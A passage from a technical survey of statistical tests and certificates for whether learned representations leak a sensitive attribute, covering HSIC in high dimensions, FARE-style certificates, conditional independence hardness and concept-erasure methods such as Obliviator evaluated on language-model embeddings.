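One way to restore uniform guarantees is to assume that dependence is smooth. Suppose the difference between the joint density and the product of the marginals has s derivatives of limited size, in an average sense known as Sobolev smoothness, and that Z and S have d dimensions in total. The permutation test of Berrett and colleagues then detects every alternative, with any chosen reliability, once ρ exceeds a constant times

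n^(−2s/(4s+d)).

They prove that no valid test can achieve a better rate in many such settings. They also report that other researchers have obtained this rate for HSIC with Gaussian kernels.

If Z and S are single numbers and s = 1, the weakest dependence a test can detect shrinks as n^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as much data. With very smooth dependence, halving it takes only about four times as much. The rate is slower in higher dimensions.

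The auditor cannot confirm the smoothness assumption from the same data, because a violation could be a fine pattern that the test misses. The assumption is especially doubtful for an encoder trained to minimise HSIC with a Gaussian kernel, because that measure gives little weight to fine dependence.

### Limiting the resolution

Zhang's binary expansion testing checks independence only up to a chosen resolution. It converts Z and S to percentiles, writes each in binary and keeps the first d digits. If the digits are recoded as +1 and −1, the truncated variables are independent exactly when every product of one or more digits of Z with one or more digits of S has expected value 0. Under independence, the signs of each product across the n observations behave like fair coin tosses. The test finds the product with the most uneven split between +1 and −1 and multiplies its p-value by the number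 of products, (2^d − 1)².

On the level-4 cross, the product of the fourth and fifth digits of both variables is always +1. At depth 5, the p-value with known marginals is therefore 2·31²/2ⁿ, or about 0.0000004 for 32 points. But the first four digits of Z and S are exactly independent, so a test at depth 4, the maximum Zhang suggests for practical use, would miss this cross no matter how large the sample.

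At depth d, the test needs on the order of 2^d/δ² observations to detect every departure of strength δ that is concentrated in a few products. Zhang proves that no test can improve on this order. The concentration condition matters because the test performed poorly in a simulation where the dependence was confined to one region. A representation that exposes only a small minority could produce this kind of dependence.

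With a finite number of cells, an auditor can calculate an upper limit on the dependence as well as test for it. This limit covers every predictor only if the encoder outputs nothing but the cell. If Z is finer than the cells, a predictor can use detail that they leave out.

### Certificates for a finite number of cells

Suppose an encoder assigns each person to one of three cells, and an auditor who did not help train it samples 5,000 people from each group.

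| Cell | Share of S = 0 | Share of S = 1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 38% | −2 points |
| B | 36% | 35% | −1 point |
| C | 24% | 27% | +3 points |

A yes-or-no predictor can only choose which cells to approve. Apart from approving everyone or no one, there are six choices. The largest gap in the sample is 3 points, from approving only cell C. For any one choice, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the population gap exceeds the sample gap by more than t to exp(−2t²/(1/n₀ + 1/n₁)), where n₀ and n₁ are the numbers sampled from the two groups. Allowing a total error probability of 5% over the six choices gives

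t = √( (1/n₀ + 1/n₁) · ln(6/0.05) / 2 ) ≈ 0.031.

We can therefore be 95% confident that no predictor built on this representation has a gap above 6.1 points. Unlike a failure to reject independence, this bound is evidence that the leak is small.

The margin depends on the size of the smaller group and on the number of cells. If one group contributes only 100 people, the margin rises from 3.1 to 15.6 points, however many people the auditor samples from the other group. With 5,000 people per group but 300 cells, there are about 2³⁰⁰ possible predictors, and the margin is 20.5 points.

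Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2022), in *FARE*, developed a practical method of this kind. Their encoder is a decision tree that gives everyone in the same leaf the same representation. The tree chooses splits that separate people by label while keeping the groups mixed within each leaf. The certificate then takes three steps, each of which uses a share of the permitted 5% error:

1. Exact binomial confidence intervals limit the proportions of the two groups in the population.
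2. Further binomial intervals, on held-out data, limit how well each leaf reveals S.
3. Hoeffding's inequality limits the average over leaves, because the auditor also has to estimate how common each leaf is.

The result is an upper limit on the best possible adversary's balanced accuracy, which is its average accuracy over the two groups. Doubling this limit and subtracting 1 gives a limit on the approval gap of any predictor. The method needs no assumptions about the shape of the data distribution, but the samples must come from the population where the predictor will be used.

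On the health insurance data, a classifier trained on one FARE representation had 79.3% accuracy and an observed gap of 26.2 points, against a certified limit of 39.1 points. Jovanović and colleagues trained 24 other classifiers on the same representation, half of them to be as unfair as possible, and all had gaps below the limit.

The certified limits are not always so close to the observed gaps. When the researchers reused representations for five other prediction tasks and required an observed gap of at most 5 points, the certified limits ranged from 12 to 57 points. The observed gap is for one classifier, so some of the difference may reflect unfairness that another classifier could exploit. The restriction to leaves also loses some information, and the best accuracy was up to 1.5 points lower than with the original data.

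*Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents FRG, a method that allows continuous representations and lets the user choose the largest acceptable gap and the confidence level. FRG trains an adversary on one part of the data and calculates a confidence limit for the adversary's gap on another part. If the limit is too high, FRG returns "No Solution Found" instead of an encoder.

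Luo and colleagues report tighter limits than FARE's, but the comparison is uneven because their guarantee assumes the best possible adversary, which training only approximates. Without that assumption, the limit applies only to one adversary's gap. In the coin example (variance 1 when S = 0, variance 4 when S = 1), a logistic regression would easily pass such a test, although another predictor has a gap of 32 points.

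### Adding noise to the representation

*Learning Smooth and Fair Representations* keeps the representation Z continuous but adds noise to it. For a deterministic encoder and a sample of n people, the worst-case error of any estimate of the largest gap is at least (1 − 1/I)ⁿ, where I is the χ² mutual information between the input X and Z. If the encoder has K possible outputs, I is K − 1, so with a million outputs and 1,000 people the error can be almost 1. For an injective encoder, I is infinite for some input distributions.

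Adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each coordinate makes I finite. If no encoder output is further than r from the origin, the expected error of a suitable estimate is at most

2·exp(r²/(2σ²)) · (1/√n₀ + 1/√n₁).

This limit depends heavily on the noise but not on the number of dimensions of Z. With 5,000 people per group, the limit is 0.09 when σ = r and 0.42 when σ = r/2. When σ = r/4, reducing it to 0.05 would take about 57 billion people per group. In one experiment on the Adult census data, σ was 0.015, so the formula gives a useful limit only if every encoder output lies within a few hundredths of the origin.

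Noise also helped in experiments on two artificial datasets, Swiss Roll (a pair of spiral-shaped surfaces) and DSprites (images of simple shapes). The table shows the median, over 100 runs, of the gap estimated by each method's own auditor and of the gap found by a new network trained on the finished representation.

| Dataset | Method | Gap by own auditor | Gap by new network |
|---|---|---|---|
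| Swiss Roll | Adversary, cross-entropy loss | 0.05 | 0.79 |
| Swiss Roll | Adversary, absolute loss | 0.04 | 0.80 |
| Swiss Roll | Added noise | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| DSprites | Adversary, cross-entropy loss | 0.02 | 0.54 |
| DSprites | Adversary, absolute loss | 0.06 | 0.39 |
| DSprites | Added noise | 0.14 | 0.20 |

The adversaries' estimates of the leakage from their own encoders were far too low. Adding noise made the estimates much closer, but they were still 5 or 6 points too low in these runs, so they were not upper limits on the leakage. On Swiss Roll, noise also raised the input reconstruction error from at most 0.09 to 1.19. Jovanović and colleagues object that a limit on the expected error guarantees nothing about the particular sample an auditor has drawn.

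### Equalized odds with a discrete label

Equalized odds requires independence given the label Y. If Y takes only a few values, the auditor can run a permutation test within each label, dividing the permitted error rate among the tests. FARE's certificate also works separately for each label.

Checking each label separately leaves smaller samples. If 10% of 10,000 people belong to a minority and 5% of each group have a positive label, only 50 minority members have a positive label. With three cells and the 5% error probability split between the two labels, the certificate's margin for positive labels is 25 percentage points.

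Ni and Huo (2025), in *Kernel-based Equalized Odds*, propose a single number for a binary label. They reweight the group with S = 1 so that its label rates match those of the group with S = 0, then calculate the MMD between the two groups. They prove that their estimate of the squared MMD has an error on the order of 1/√n for every neural encoder in a class at once. When the true MMD is near zero, this implies an error on the order of n^(−1/4) in the MMD itself. The guarantee covers only predictors from a limited set of kernel functions, which excludes most threshold rules.

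Ni and Huo state that when Y and S are independent, minimising their measure enforces both demographic parity and equalized odds. This is not correct for equalized odds, because group differences within the two labels can cancel. Let Y and S be independent fair coins, and let Z = 1 when S = Y and 0 otherwise. Z then equals 1 half the time in each group, so the measure is zero. But a predictor that approves everyone with Z = 1 accepts every qualified person (Y = 1) with S = 1 and no qualified person with S = 0. Calculating a separate MMD for each label avoids this problem.

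### Equalized odds with a continuous label

If Y is continuous, such as income or blood pressure, the sample may contain no two people with the same label. Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, prove that if a test's false-alarm rate is at most α for every conditionally independent distribution with a density, its power is at most α against every alternative. A valid test of plain independence must miss some alternatives, but a valid test of conditional independence can do no better against any alternative than ignoring the data and rejecting at random with probability α. The result also holds when S is binary.

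Conditional independence can depend on digits of Y too fine to matter in practice. In any population where Z and S are dependent given Y, we can keep the first ten decimal places of Y and change the later ones so that they encode S. The new Y determines S, so Z and S are conditionally independent given the new Y. The data barely change, so a test that often rejects conditional independence in the original population would often reject it in the new one too, where the rejection is a false alarm. The full proof also covers tests that examine the later digits.

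Most practical tests guarantee only that, for each conditionally independent distribution, the false-alarm rate eventually falls to α or below, though this may take a very large sample. Sutherland proved that no such test can also detect every form of conditional dependence, settling an open question. For any such test and any ε > 0, there is a conditionally dependent distribution on which its power stays at or below α + ε in the long run, even if the dependent distributions must have smooth densities.

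Sutherland also shows that a test with only the weaker guarantee can have some power. The test uses a consistent estimate of a conditional dependence measure that is zero only under conditional independence. It rejects with a probability that rises from α to 1 as the estimate rises from 0 to a chosen threshold. As the sample grows, the test's power approaches a limit above α for every alternative, and that limit is 1 when the dependence measure is above the threshold. Lowering the threshold towards zero as the sample grows would detect every alternative, but for at least one conditionally independent distribution, the false-alarm rate would then approach 1 along some sequence of sample sizes.

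A useful test therefore needs assumptions about how Z and S vary with Y. If their joint distribution changes slowly with Y, the auditor can group people with similar incomes into brackets. Brackets that are too wide cause false alarms, because income may still differ between the groups within a bracket and Z may legitimately reflect that difference. Narrow brackets contain too few people. Alternatively, if the auditor knows the probability of S = 1 at each income, perhaps from a census, they can replace the shuffled attributes with ones simulated from those probabilities, which makes the test valid again.

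Shah and Peters propose a third option for single numbers Z and S, which is to predict each from Y by regression and test whether the prediction errors are correlated. The test is valid in large samples, under mild conditions, if the product of the two regressions' mean squared errors in estimating the conditional averages shrinks faster than 1/n. But it checks only for covariance, so it would miss the leak if Z followed the coin example within every label.

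Testing the prediction errors for full independence would detect that leak, but it can raise false alarms. In an example from Shah and Peters, Z and S are each Y multiplied by its own independent noise. Z and S are independent given Y, but both sets of errors are larger when Y is far from zero, so the squared errors are correlated. Ferrara's audit method for rankings, CONDOR, uses kernels to remove the influence of legitimate features from both the ranking and the protected attribute, then measures the distance correlation between what remains of each. A method like this can raise the same false alarms if it removes only the features' effect on averages.

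## Kernel measures on high-dimensional representations

Neural network embeddings of words, sentences and images have hundreds or thousands of coordinates. With that many, HSIC can lose most of its sensitivity to nonlinear dependence, even when its kernels are characteristic. Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2019) proved in *Distance-Based and RKHS-Based Dependence Metrics in High Dimension* that when the number of coordinates grows much faster than the sample size, sample HSIC and distance covariance both approach a multiple of the sum of squared covariances between coordinates. Both measures then detect little more than HSIC with a linear kernel would.

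### Why the kernel becomes linear

Suppose Z has d independent coordinates, each N(0,1). The squared distance between two people's representations is a sum of d terms that average 2, so its mean is 2d. Its standard deviation grows more slowly, as √(8d), because high and low terms largely cancel. The ratio of standard deviation to mean is √(2/d), which is 141% for one coordinate. For 768 coordinates, a common embedding size, it is 5%, so almost every pair of people is about equally far apart.

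Let m be the average squared distance, and write the squared distance for a particular pair as m(1 + δ). Researchers usually set the bandwidth σ near the median distance, so that σ² is close to m. The Gaussian kernel is then

exp(−(1 + δ)/2) = e^(−1/2) · (1 − δ/2 + δ²/8 − …).

When δ is about 0.05, the δ² term is only about 1% of the δ term. Dropping it leaves a kernel that is linear in the squared distance, |z|² + |z'|² − 2z·z'. Centring removes all but the last term, as it did in the link between HSIC and distance covariance. What remains is e^(−1/2)/m times the inner product of the centred vectors, which is a linear kernel. If S also has many coordinates, the same steps apply to its kernel, and

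HSIC(Z,S) ≈ e^(−1)/(m_Z·m_S) · Σᵢ Σⱼ Cov(Zᵢ,Sⱼ)².

Distance covariance behaves in the same way, because √(1 + δ) is also nearly linear when δ is small.

The first of the theorem's three main conditions is that the coordinates of Z depend only weakly on one another, so that δ shrinks as d grows. The coordinates of S must meet the same condition.

Second, the bandwidth must grow with the distances, which is hard to avoid in practice. With σ = 1 and d = 768, a typical kernel value is exp(−768), which a computer rounds to zero. A compromise such as σ² = m/20 makes the kernel nonlinear again, but typical values are about 0.00005, so the few closest pairs dominate the estimate.

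Third, the sample size must stay fixed or grow more slowly than √d, which is about 28 when d = 768. Most audits use far more people than that. With more data, the terms that the approximation drops can become detectable, because the population HSIC is still zero only when the representation and the attribute are independent.

### Binary attributes

The theorem assumes that S has many coordinates too, which rules out attributes such as sex. Chakraborty and Zhang (2019), in *A New Framework for Distance and Kernel-based Metrics in High Dimensions*, studied the case where only one side grows. Distance covariance then approaches a sum with one term for each coordinate of Z, and a term is zero exactly when the average of that coordinate does not depend on S. For a binary attribute and a Gaussian kernel, the expansion above gives

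MMD² ≈ 0.61 · ‖difference between the group means‖² / m.

HSIC has in effect turned into Dep, the measure that Sadeghi and colleagues get by choosing a linear kernel on Z.

A large difference in total variance is an exception, because distances then do not concentrate around a single value. Suppose every coordinate follows the coin example, with variance 1 when S = 0 and variance 4 when S = 1. Typical distances are √(2d) within the narrow group, √(8d) within the wide group and √(5d) between them. The energy distance, the distance-based counterpart of MMD², is twice the average distance between the groups minus the sum of the average distances within them. Here it is about 0.23·√d, so the leak is easy to detect. Chakraborty and Zhang prove that the leading term of the energy distance is zero exactly when the groups have the same means and the same total variance.

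Differences in the variances of single coordinates can therefore cancel. If half of the coordinates follow the coin example and the other half follow it with the groups swapped, all typical distances are √(5d). The best predictor, which compares the sums of squares in the two halves, improves quickly as d grows, while HSIC falls.

| Coordinates | Accuracy of best predictor | HSIC, σ² = m |
|---|---|---|
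| 2 | 70% | 0.0034 |
| 10 | 92% | 0.0012 |
| 100 | over 99.99% | 0.00013 |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | 0.000014 |

The problem is somewhat smaller than the fall in HSIC suggests, because HSIC's sampling error also shrinks as d grows. By a rough calculation, a permutation test at the 5% level detects this leak 80% of the time with about 39·√d people, or 1,200 people for 1,000 coordinates. That sample size is feasible, but large for a leak that identifies nearly everyone's group.

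A leak in only one coordinate is much harder to find. If one coordinate follows the coin example and the others are N(0,1) noise, the same calculation gives a required sample of about 4·d^1.5 people. Detecting the leak takes about 100 people when the coordinate is tested alone, roughly 4,000 when it is one of 100 coordinates, and nearly 90,000 when it is one of 768.

### Simulations

Zhu and colleagues generated normal vectors X and computed each coordinate of Y from the matching coordinate of X, either by squaring it or by taking the logarithm of its absolute value. X determines Y, but every covariance between them is zero. The table shows how often permutation tests at the 5% level detected the dependence with 60 observations. The last column is for a test that sums a separate HSIC for each pair of coordinates.

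| Relation | Coordinates of X | Gaussian HSIC | Laplace HSIC | Coordinatewise Gaussian HSIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square, independent coordinates | 5 | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Square, independent coordinates | 30 | 36% | 78% | 100% |
| Square, correlated coordinates | 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Square, correlated coordinates | 30 | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| Logarithm, independent coordinates | 5 | 81% | 99.7% | 100% |
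| Logarithm, independent coordinates | 30 | 12% | 22% | 100% |

The Laplace kernel may have done better because the ratio of the δ² term to the δ term in its expansion is twice as large as for the Gaussian kernel. For plain distance, this ratio has the same size as for the Gaussian kernel, and distance covariance had almost the same power as the Gaussian kernel, 35% in the second row.

*Learning Representations for Independence Testing* (Xu, Liu and Sutherland, 2024) reports a similar loss with a single pair of dependent coordinates. The pair came from an equal mixture of two normal distributions with correlations of 0.5 and −0.5, so its overall correlation was zero. Gaussian HSIC with the median bandwidth detected the dependence reliably when X and Y had 4 coordinates in total, but struggled when added noise coordinates raised the total to 10 or 15.

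### Do neural embeddings meet the conditions?

The coordinates of an embedding are all functions of the same input, so they may depend on one another strongly. For normal coordinates with covariance matrix Σ, the relative spread of squared distances is √(2/D), where

D = (tr Σ)² / tr(Σ²).

D acts as an effective number of dimensions. It equals d when the coordinates are uncorrelated with equal variances, and it is close to 1 when a single direction accounts for almost all the variance. The simulation with correlated coordinates used a correlation of 0.7 between neighbours, which makes D about 11 instead of 30. This smaller D is consistent with the higher power of 92%.

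Zhu and colleagues give an example of dependence their theorem allows: a few shared factors drive all the coordinates. The factors may contribute variance of order √d to a total of order d, so their share must shrink towards zero as d grows. An embedding that lies near a low-dimensional surface violates this condition. The distances between its points vary widely however many coordinates it has, and a Gaussian kernel can respond to the shape of the surface. Clusters have a similar effect, since distances within a cluster are shorter than distances between clusters.

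There are also reasons to expect a loss of power in embeddings. The loss starts at 10 to 30 dimensions in these simulations, so an effective dimension far below 768 may still be too high. Common processing steps can also raise the effective dimension. For example, whitening, which makes the coordinates uncorrelated with equal variances, sets D to d. Clusters may not help with equalized odds, because measuring dependence within a label removes the variation between clusters if each cluster matches a label.

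Dilution can also occur when the effective dimension is low. If ten directions carry most of the variance and S leaks through an eleventh, the distances mostly reflect the first ten.

The theorem therefore probably does not hold for most raw embeddings, but its practical warning still seems relevant. The simulations used artificial vectors, so they cannot show how severe the loss is for a particular encoder. An auditor can check this directly by computing the relative spread of squared distances in the sample. A spread near 5% means that the kernel is almost linear, while 50% leaves room for nonlinear effects. The auditor can also invent an attribute that depends only on the square of one centred coordinate and see whether the test detects the dependence at the available sample size.

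### Measuring each coordinate separately

The coordinatewise test in the table sums low-dimensional measures, so the distances never concentrate. It loses little signal when dependence is linear. For normal vectors whose coordinates are independent within each vector, Zhu and colleagues prove that the signal in the coordinatewise distance test is at least 79% of that in the joint test.

The main weakness of summing coordinatewise measures is that the sum misses joint effects. Let Z₁ and Z₂ be independent and equal to +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let S = 1 when they differ (an exclusive-or). Each coordinate alone is independent of S, so any sum of coordinatewise measures is zero, although the two coordinates together determine S. Joint HSIC with σ² = m is 0.019 for this pair. If 766 coordinates of similar coin-flip noise are added, joint HSIC falls to about 0.00000013 and a test would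 need roughly 150,000 people, so the joint measure is of little use at that size either.

Coordinatewise measures also depend on the choice of axes. If an encoder outputs Z₁ + Z₂ and Z₁ − Z₂ instead, Z₁ + Z₂ is zero exactly when S = 1, so a coordinatewise measure detects the dependence, and the reverse change would hide it. An encoder trained with a coordinatewise penalty could therefore lower the penalty by rotating its output, and the first layer of any later network could undo the rotation. Gaussian HSIC avoids this problem because rotation leaves distances unchanged.

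Chakraborty and Zhang propose a distance that divides the coordinates into small groups, adds up the distances within the groups and takes the square root. With one coordinate per group, the distance between z and z' is √(Σ|zⱼ − z'ⱼ|). The resulting dependence measure is zero only under independence in low dimensions, but behaves like a sum of groupwise measures in high dimensions, where the computation needed for the test grows only linearly with d. In the example with swapped variances, the leading term is about 0.07·√d for the new energy distance and zero for the ordinary one.

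This measure can detect an exclusive-or of two coordinates in high dimensions if both are in the same group. But 768 coordinates form 294,528 pairs, and Chakraborty and Zhang leave the choice of groups to subject knowledge, which rarely exists for the coordinates of an embedding. Larger groups bring back the original problem. Chakraborty and Zhang's two-sample test has no power in high dimensions when every group of coordinates has the same distribution in both populations, and they conjecture that distance and kernel measures may have some intrinsic difficulty here.

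### Learning the kernel

Xu and colleagues instead train a neural network f to extract useful features, then apply a Gaussian kernel to those features. Their kernel is

k(z,z') = (1 − ε)·κ(f(z), f(z')) + ε·q(z,z'),

where κ and q are Gaussian kernels and ε is a learned weight between 0 and 1. The second term keeps the kernel characteristic even if f discards information. The other variable gets a kernel of the same form.

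Training maximises an estimate of HSIC divided by its standard deviation, because this ratio largely determines the test's power in large samples. A larger HSIC alone might come with proportionally more noise. Training uses one part of the data and a permutation test uses another, so the false-alarm rate stays at or below its nominal level however badly the training goes.

They give an extreme example of what this can achieve. Suppose X and Y are independent normal random variables, except that their fifteenth decimal places are always equal. An ordinary kernel would need an enormous amount of data to detect this dependence, but a feature that extracts the fifteenth decimal place makes it obvious.

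With large training sets, the learned kernels generally needed the fewest test observations to reach full power. The experiments included the normal mixture with up to 50 coordinates and simulated brain cells whose firing depends subtly on the direction of a moving rat's head. Tuning only the bandwidth worked on an easier problem but did poorly on the rat data, which suggests that no Gaussian kernel on the raw input was suitable.

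Learning a kernel uses data that could otherwise go to the test. In one comparison, the researchers kept only 10% of the observations for the test and used the rest for training and validation. On small datasets, methods that tested on every observation beat some of the learned ones, while on large datasets the order reversed. If a learned kernel finds no dependence, S may still be recoverable from the representation, as it may be after a failed probe.

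### Projecting to a few dimensions

Another remedy is to search for the low-dimensional projections that show the strongest dependence. *Max-Sliced Mutual Information* (Tsur, Goldfeld and Greenewald, 2023) defines its measure as the largest mutual information between k-dimensional linear projections of the two variables, with k usually small. Training optimizes the projections together with a neural network that estimates the mutual information.

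Even with k = 1, the measure is zero only when Z and S are independent. If a·Z and b·S are independent for all vectors a and b, then the average of exp(i(a·Z + b·S)) is the product of the averages of exp(i a·Z) and exp(i b·S). These averages determine the joint distribution, so Z and S are independent. The argument also works for a binary S, although Tsur and colleagues assume continuous variables throughout.

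Projection handles the exclusive-or example because Z₁ + Z₂ is a one-dimensional projection that determines S. It works less well when information about S is spread over many coordinates. In the example with swapped variances, the best one-dimensional projection is a single coordinate, which reduces the problem to the coin example. Max-sliced mutual information with k = 1 is therefore 0.093 nats for every d, although the full mutual information approaches its maximum of 0.69 nats as d grows. A predictor that uses all the coordinates can therefore recover much more about S than one that uses the best single projection.

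For smooth densities on a bounded region, Tsur and colleagues bound the expected error of an estimator with ℓ neurons and n observations by a constant times

√k · (1/√ℓ + k/√n).

The number of coordinates, d, does not appear in the exponents, but the constant depends on the size of the region, which usually grows with d. The bound also assumes that training finds the best network and projections, which may be the hardest part when only one direction among 768 is informative.

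Their fairness experiment appears to use the same census task as Grari and colleagues, predicting child poverty with the share of women in each tract as S. The encoder produced an 80-dimensional Z. The penalty was a multiple of max-sliced mutual information, and neural networks estimated the maximal correlation (HGR) afterwards. The comparison method, Slice, is an earlier approach based on a generalised correlation. The values are medians over ten runs.

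| Training penalty | HGR with child poverty | HGR with share of women |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.949 | 0.795 |
| Slice | 0.967 | 0.116 |
| Max-sliced, k = 1 | 0.955 | 0.220 |
| Max-sliced, k = 2 | 0.958 | 0.099 |
| Max-sliced, k = 6 | 0.957 | 0.026 |
| Max-sliced, k = 7 | 0.933 | 0.047 |

Using one dimension did not beat Slice, but using two or more did, with little or no loss of usefulness. The lowest value, at k = 6, may be slightly too low if the same data were used to choose k.

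Grari and colleagues estimated an HGR with S of only 0.212 for an unpenalised model's predictions, which is lower than the value in the first row. The models and estimators differ, but the gap suggests how much more an 80-dimensional representation can reveal about S than a single prediction.

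## Removing attributes from embeddings: methods, probes and results

The usual check on concept erasure is to train new probes on the erased embeddings and see whether they recover the sensitive attribute S. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues, 2022) used an early kernel method to remove gender from GloVe word embeddings. Some classifiers could no longer recover gender afterward, but a neural network with one hidden layer still recovered it 97% of the time.

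### Protection against one kernel

Earlier linear methods delete a direction from the embedding while training a linear classifier to recover the sensitive attribute S from what remains. Ravfogel and colleagues did the same with kernel features, which they approximated with 1,024 numbers per word. They then trained a network to turn the original embedding into a new one whose kernel features match those left after the deletion.

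The classifiers had to tell male-biased words from female-biased ones. Before erasure, they were right more than 99% of the time with every kernel. The table shows their accuracy afterwards.

| Kernel used for erasure | Classifier with the same kernel | Classifier with another polynomial kernel | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 54% | 98% | 97% |
| Polynomial | 59% | 98% | 97% |
| Gaussian | 69% | 98% | 97% |
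| Laplace | 75% | 98% | 97% |

Erasure with a polynomial kernel did not even stop a polynomial classifier with different settings. Combining several kernels did not help either.

The erasure did little other damage, as the correlation between the embeddings' word similarities and human ratings stayed close to 0.40. A standard score for stereotyped associations, such as linking male names with science, fell by about half with every kernel, including the linear one. A bias score can therefore improve substantially while gender remains almost fully recoverable.

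### Why the protection did not transfer

Ravfogel and colleagues point out that each kernel has its own features. Deleting the features that separate the groups under one kernel need not affect the features of another.

Akbari and colleagues add a second reason, which applies even within one feature space. Deleting a direction there is still linear erasure, so it leaves nonlinear patterns among the remaining features. In the coin example (variance 1 when S = 0, variance 4 when S = 1), the kernel (1 + zz')² has features 1, √2·z and z². The groups' averages are (1, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 4), which differ only in the last feature. Deleting that feature makes the averages equal, so no linear predictor of S has a lower expected squared error than a constant guess. But z² can still be recovered by squaring the second feature and halving the result.

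As with Dep, equal averages would imply independence only under a normality assumption, which fails here.

### Obliviator

Akbari and colleagues designed Obliviator to remove these remaining patterns. A small network turns the original embedding X into a new representation Z. The HSIC penalty applies a Gaussian kernel to Z itself, so it covers nonlinear functions of Z. Unlike with Dep, no formula gives the best network, so Obliviator works in rounds of two steps.

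In the first step of round i, a new network with one hidden layer takes the current embedding Xᵢ and outputs Zᵢ. Training minimises

HSIC(Zᵢ,S) − a·HSIC(Zᵢ,X) − b·HSIC(Zᵢ,Xᵢ) − c·HSIC(Zᵢ,Y),

where Y is the task label. With task labels, the weights were a = 0.02, b = 0.05 and c = 4. Without them, c is zero and the other two terms have to preserve the useful content. Akbari and colleagues keep all three terms when labels are available, because HSIC is a sum and training may sacrifice a weak part of it. Task information that barely contributes to the HSIC with Y may contribute more to the HSIC with X.

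The second step finds functions of Zᵢ that have zero sample covariance with every function of S in an RKHS. Among these, it selects those with the largest squared covariances with X, Xᵢ and Y by solving an eigenvalue problem. The values of the selected functions become the embedding for the next round. On its own, this step would have the same weakness as kernelised erasure, so the next round trains a new network and again applies the HSIC penalty to its output.

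The rounds also shrink the embedding, which had only three coordinates at one stage of an experiment. A smaller embedding should help the penalty detect nonlinear dependence, because a Gaussian kernel is almost linear when there are many weakly dependent coordinates.

### Experiments with Obliviator

The main dataset, Bias in Bios, contains short biographies. The task is to classify them into 28 professions, and the sensitive attribute is gender. Two other datasets, DIAL-Sentiment and DIAL-Mention, contain tweets with race as the attribute, although the race labels are proxies based on dialect. The task in DIAL-Sentiment is to tell happy tweets from sad ones, and the task in DIAL-Mention is to tell whether a tweet mentions another user.

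Akbari and colleagues took embeddings from BERT, GPT-2, Llama-3.2-1B and DeepSeek-LLM-7B. For each erased embedding, they trained three neural networks and seven support vector machines with Gaussian kernels to recover S, then reported the highest accuracy. Chance accuracy is the accuracy of always guessing the larger group.

Obliviator brought this accuracy close to chance on all three datasets. On BERT embeddings fine-tuned for the task, the best competing method left it 12 points above chance on DIAL-Mention, 13 on DIAL-Sentiment and 14 on the biographies. With the original BERT embeddings and no task labels, the gaps were 12, 9 and 8 points.

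On fine-tuned biographies with task labels, erasure took about five minutes to lower gender accuracy from over 99% to 63%, and another 93 minutes to lower it the final nine points.

One result is hard to reconcile with complete erasure. For frozen BERT embeddings of the biographies, Obliviator reduced the average difference between men and women in how often a classifier predicted each profession only from 2.0 to 1.5 percentage points. If the average counts all 28 professions equally, the differences after erasure add up to 41 points, and the total variation distance between the two groups' predictions is half of that. Someone who saw only the predicted profession could then guess gender with a balanced accuracy of about 60%, compared with 50% under complete erasure. The discrepancy may arise because the figures come from an intermediate stage of erasure, or because the average gives larger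 professions more weight.

Erasure reduced sentiment accuracy more when race and sentiment were associated. In a version of DIAL-Sentiment with no association, lowering the accuracy of race prediction to 55% reduced sentiment accuracy from 75.4% to 74.5%. When 80% of happy tweets and 20% of sad tweets were in African-American English, erasure reduced sentiment accuracy from 72.4% to 57.8%. Akbari and colleagues attribute this to a biased estimate of HSIC, but a perfect estimate would not solve the problem, because race predicts sentiment in that sample and removing information about race also removes information about sentiment.

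Llama and DeepSeek embeddings lost less task accuracy than BERT embeddings. Akbari and colleagues suggest that more capable models separate attributes from useful content more cleanly. The evidence for a trend is weak because the four models also differ in architecture and embedding size. The largest has 7 billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards, so the results may not carry over to current frontier models.

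### A conditional autoencoder

Simai and colleagues use HSIC only to remove the attribute, because they consider it a poor quantity to maximise. To preserve everything else, they train an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress an input and then reconstruct it. The encoder turns X into Z, and the decoder reconstructs X from Z together with the true value of S. Training minimises

average ‖X − decoder(Z,S)‖² + λ·HSIC(Z,S).

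Since the decoder receives S separately, the encoder can leave it out of Z without making the reconstruction worse. The method needs no task labels.

The argument for reconstruction uses mutual information I and entropy H, a measure of uncertainty. If Z is a deterministic function of X, learning S in addition to X reveals nothing further about Z, so I(X;Z) = I(X,S;Z). The chain rule splits the right-hand side into I(S;Z) + I(X;Z|S). If Z and S are independent, the first term is zero, which leaves

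I(X;Z) = H(X|S) − H(X|Z,S).

The encoder cannot change H(X|S), so preserving as much information about X as possible means minimising H(X|Z,S), the uncertainty about X that remains once Z and S are known. Perfect reconstruction reduces this uncertainty to zero. Any Z that is independent of S and allows perfect reconstruction therefore retains as much information about X as any deterministic representation independent of S can.

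This theorem is about ideal solutions, and Simai and colleagues do not claim that training finds one. They also assume that X combines S with other content independent of S. Biographies violate this assumption because men and women are unevenly distributed across professions. In a simulation where the assumption failed to varying degrees, probes for S stayed near chance, but the encoder gradually lost the content associated with S.

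The table compares the two methods on Bias in Bios at similar levels of gender recovery. The figures for Obliviator cover its versions without and with profession labels. Always guessing "male" would be right 53.7% of the time.

| Embeddings | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy, autoencoder | Profession accuracy, Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56% | 74% | 56% and 61% |
| GPT-2 | 58% | 70% | 56–65% |
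| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | 57% | 76% | 50–70% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 63% | 81% | 66–74% |

Profession accuracy on the original BERT embeddings was about 80.5%, so the autoencoder reduced it by only six or seven points. The Llama comparison is less informative about full erasure, because gender accuracy was still nine points above chance.

These numbers are somewhat optimistic because Simai and colleagues trained five versions with each method and reported the one that best combined high task accuracy with low attribute accuracy. This favours runs in which the probes happened to do badly, though it should distort comparisons between methods less than the absolute values. The result also depends on training length. In a separate test of the settings, gender accuracy was 60% after 200 passes through the data and 55% after 500.

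### What a near-chance probe shows

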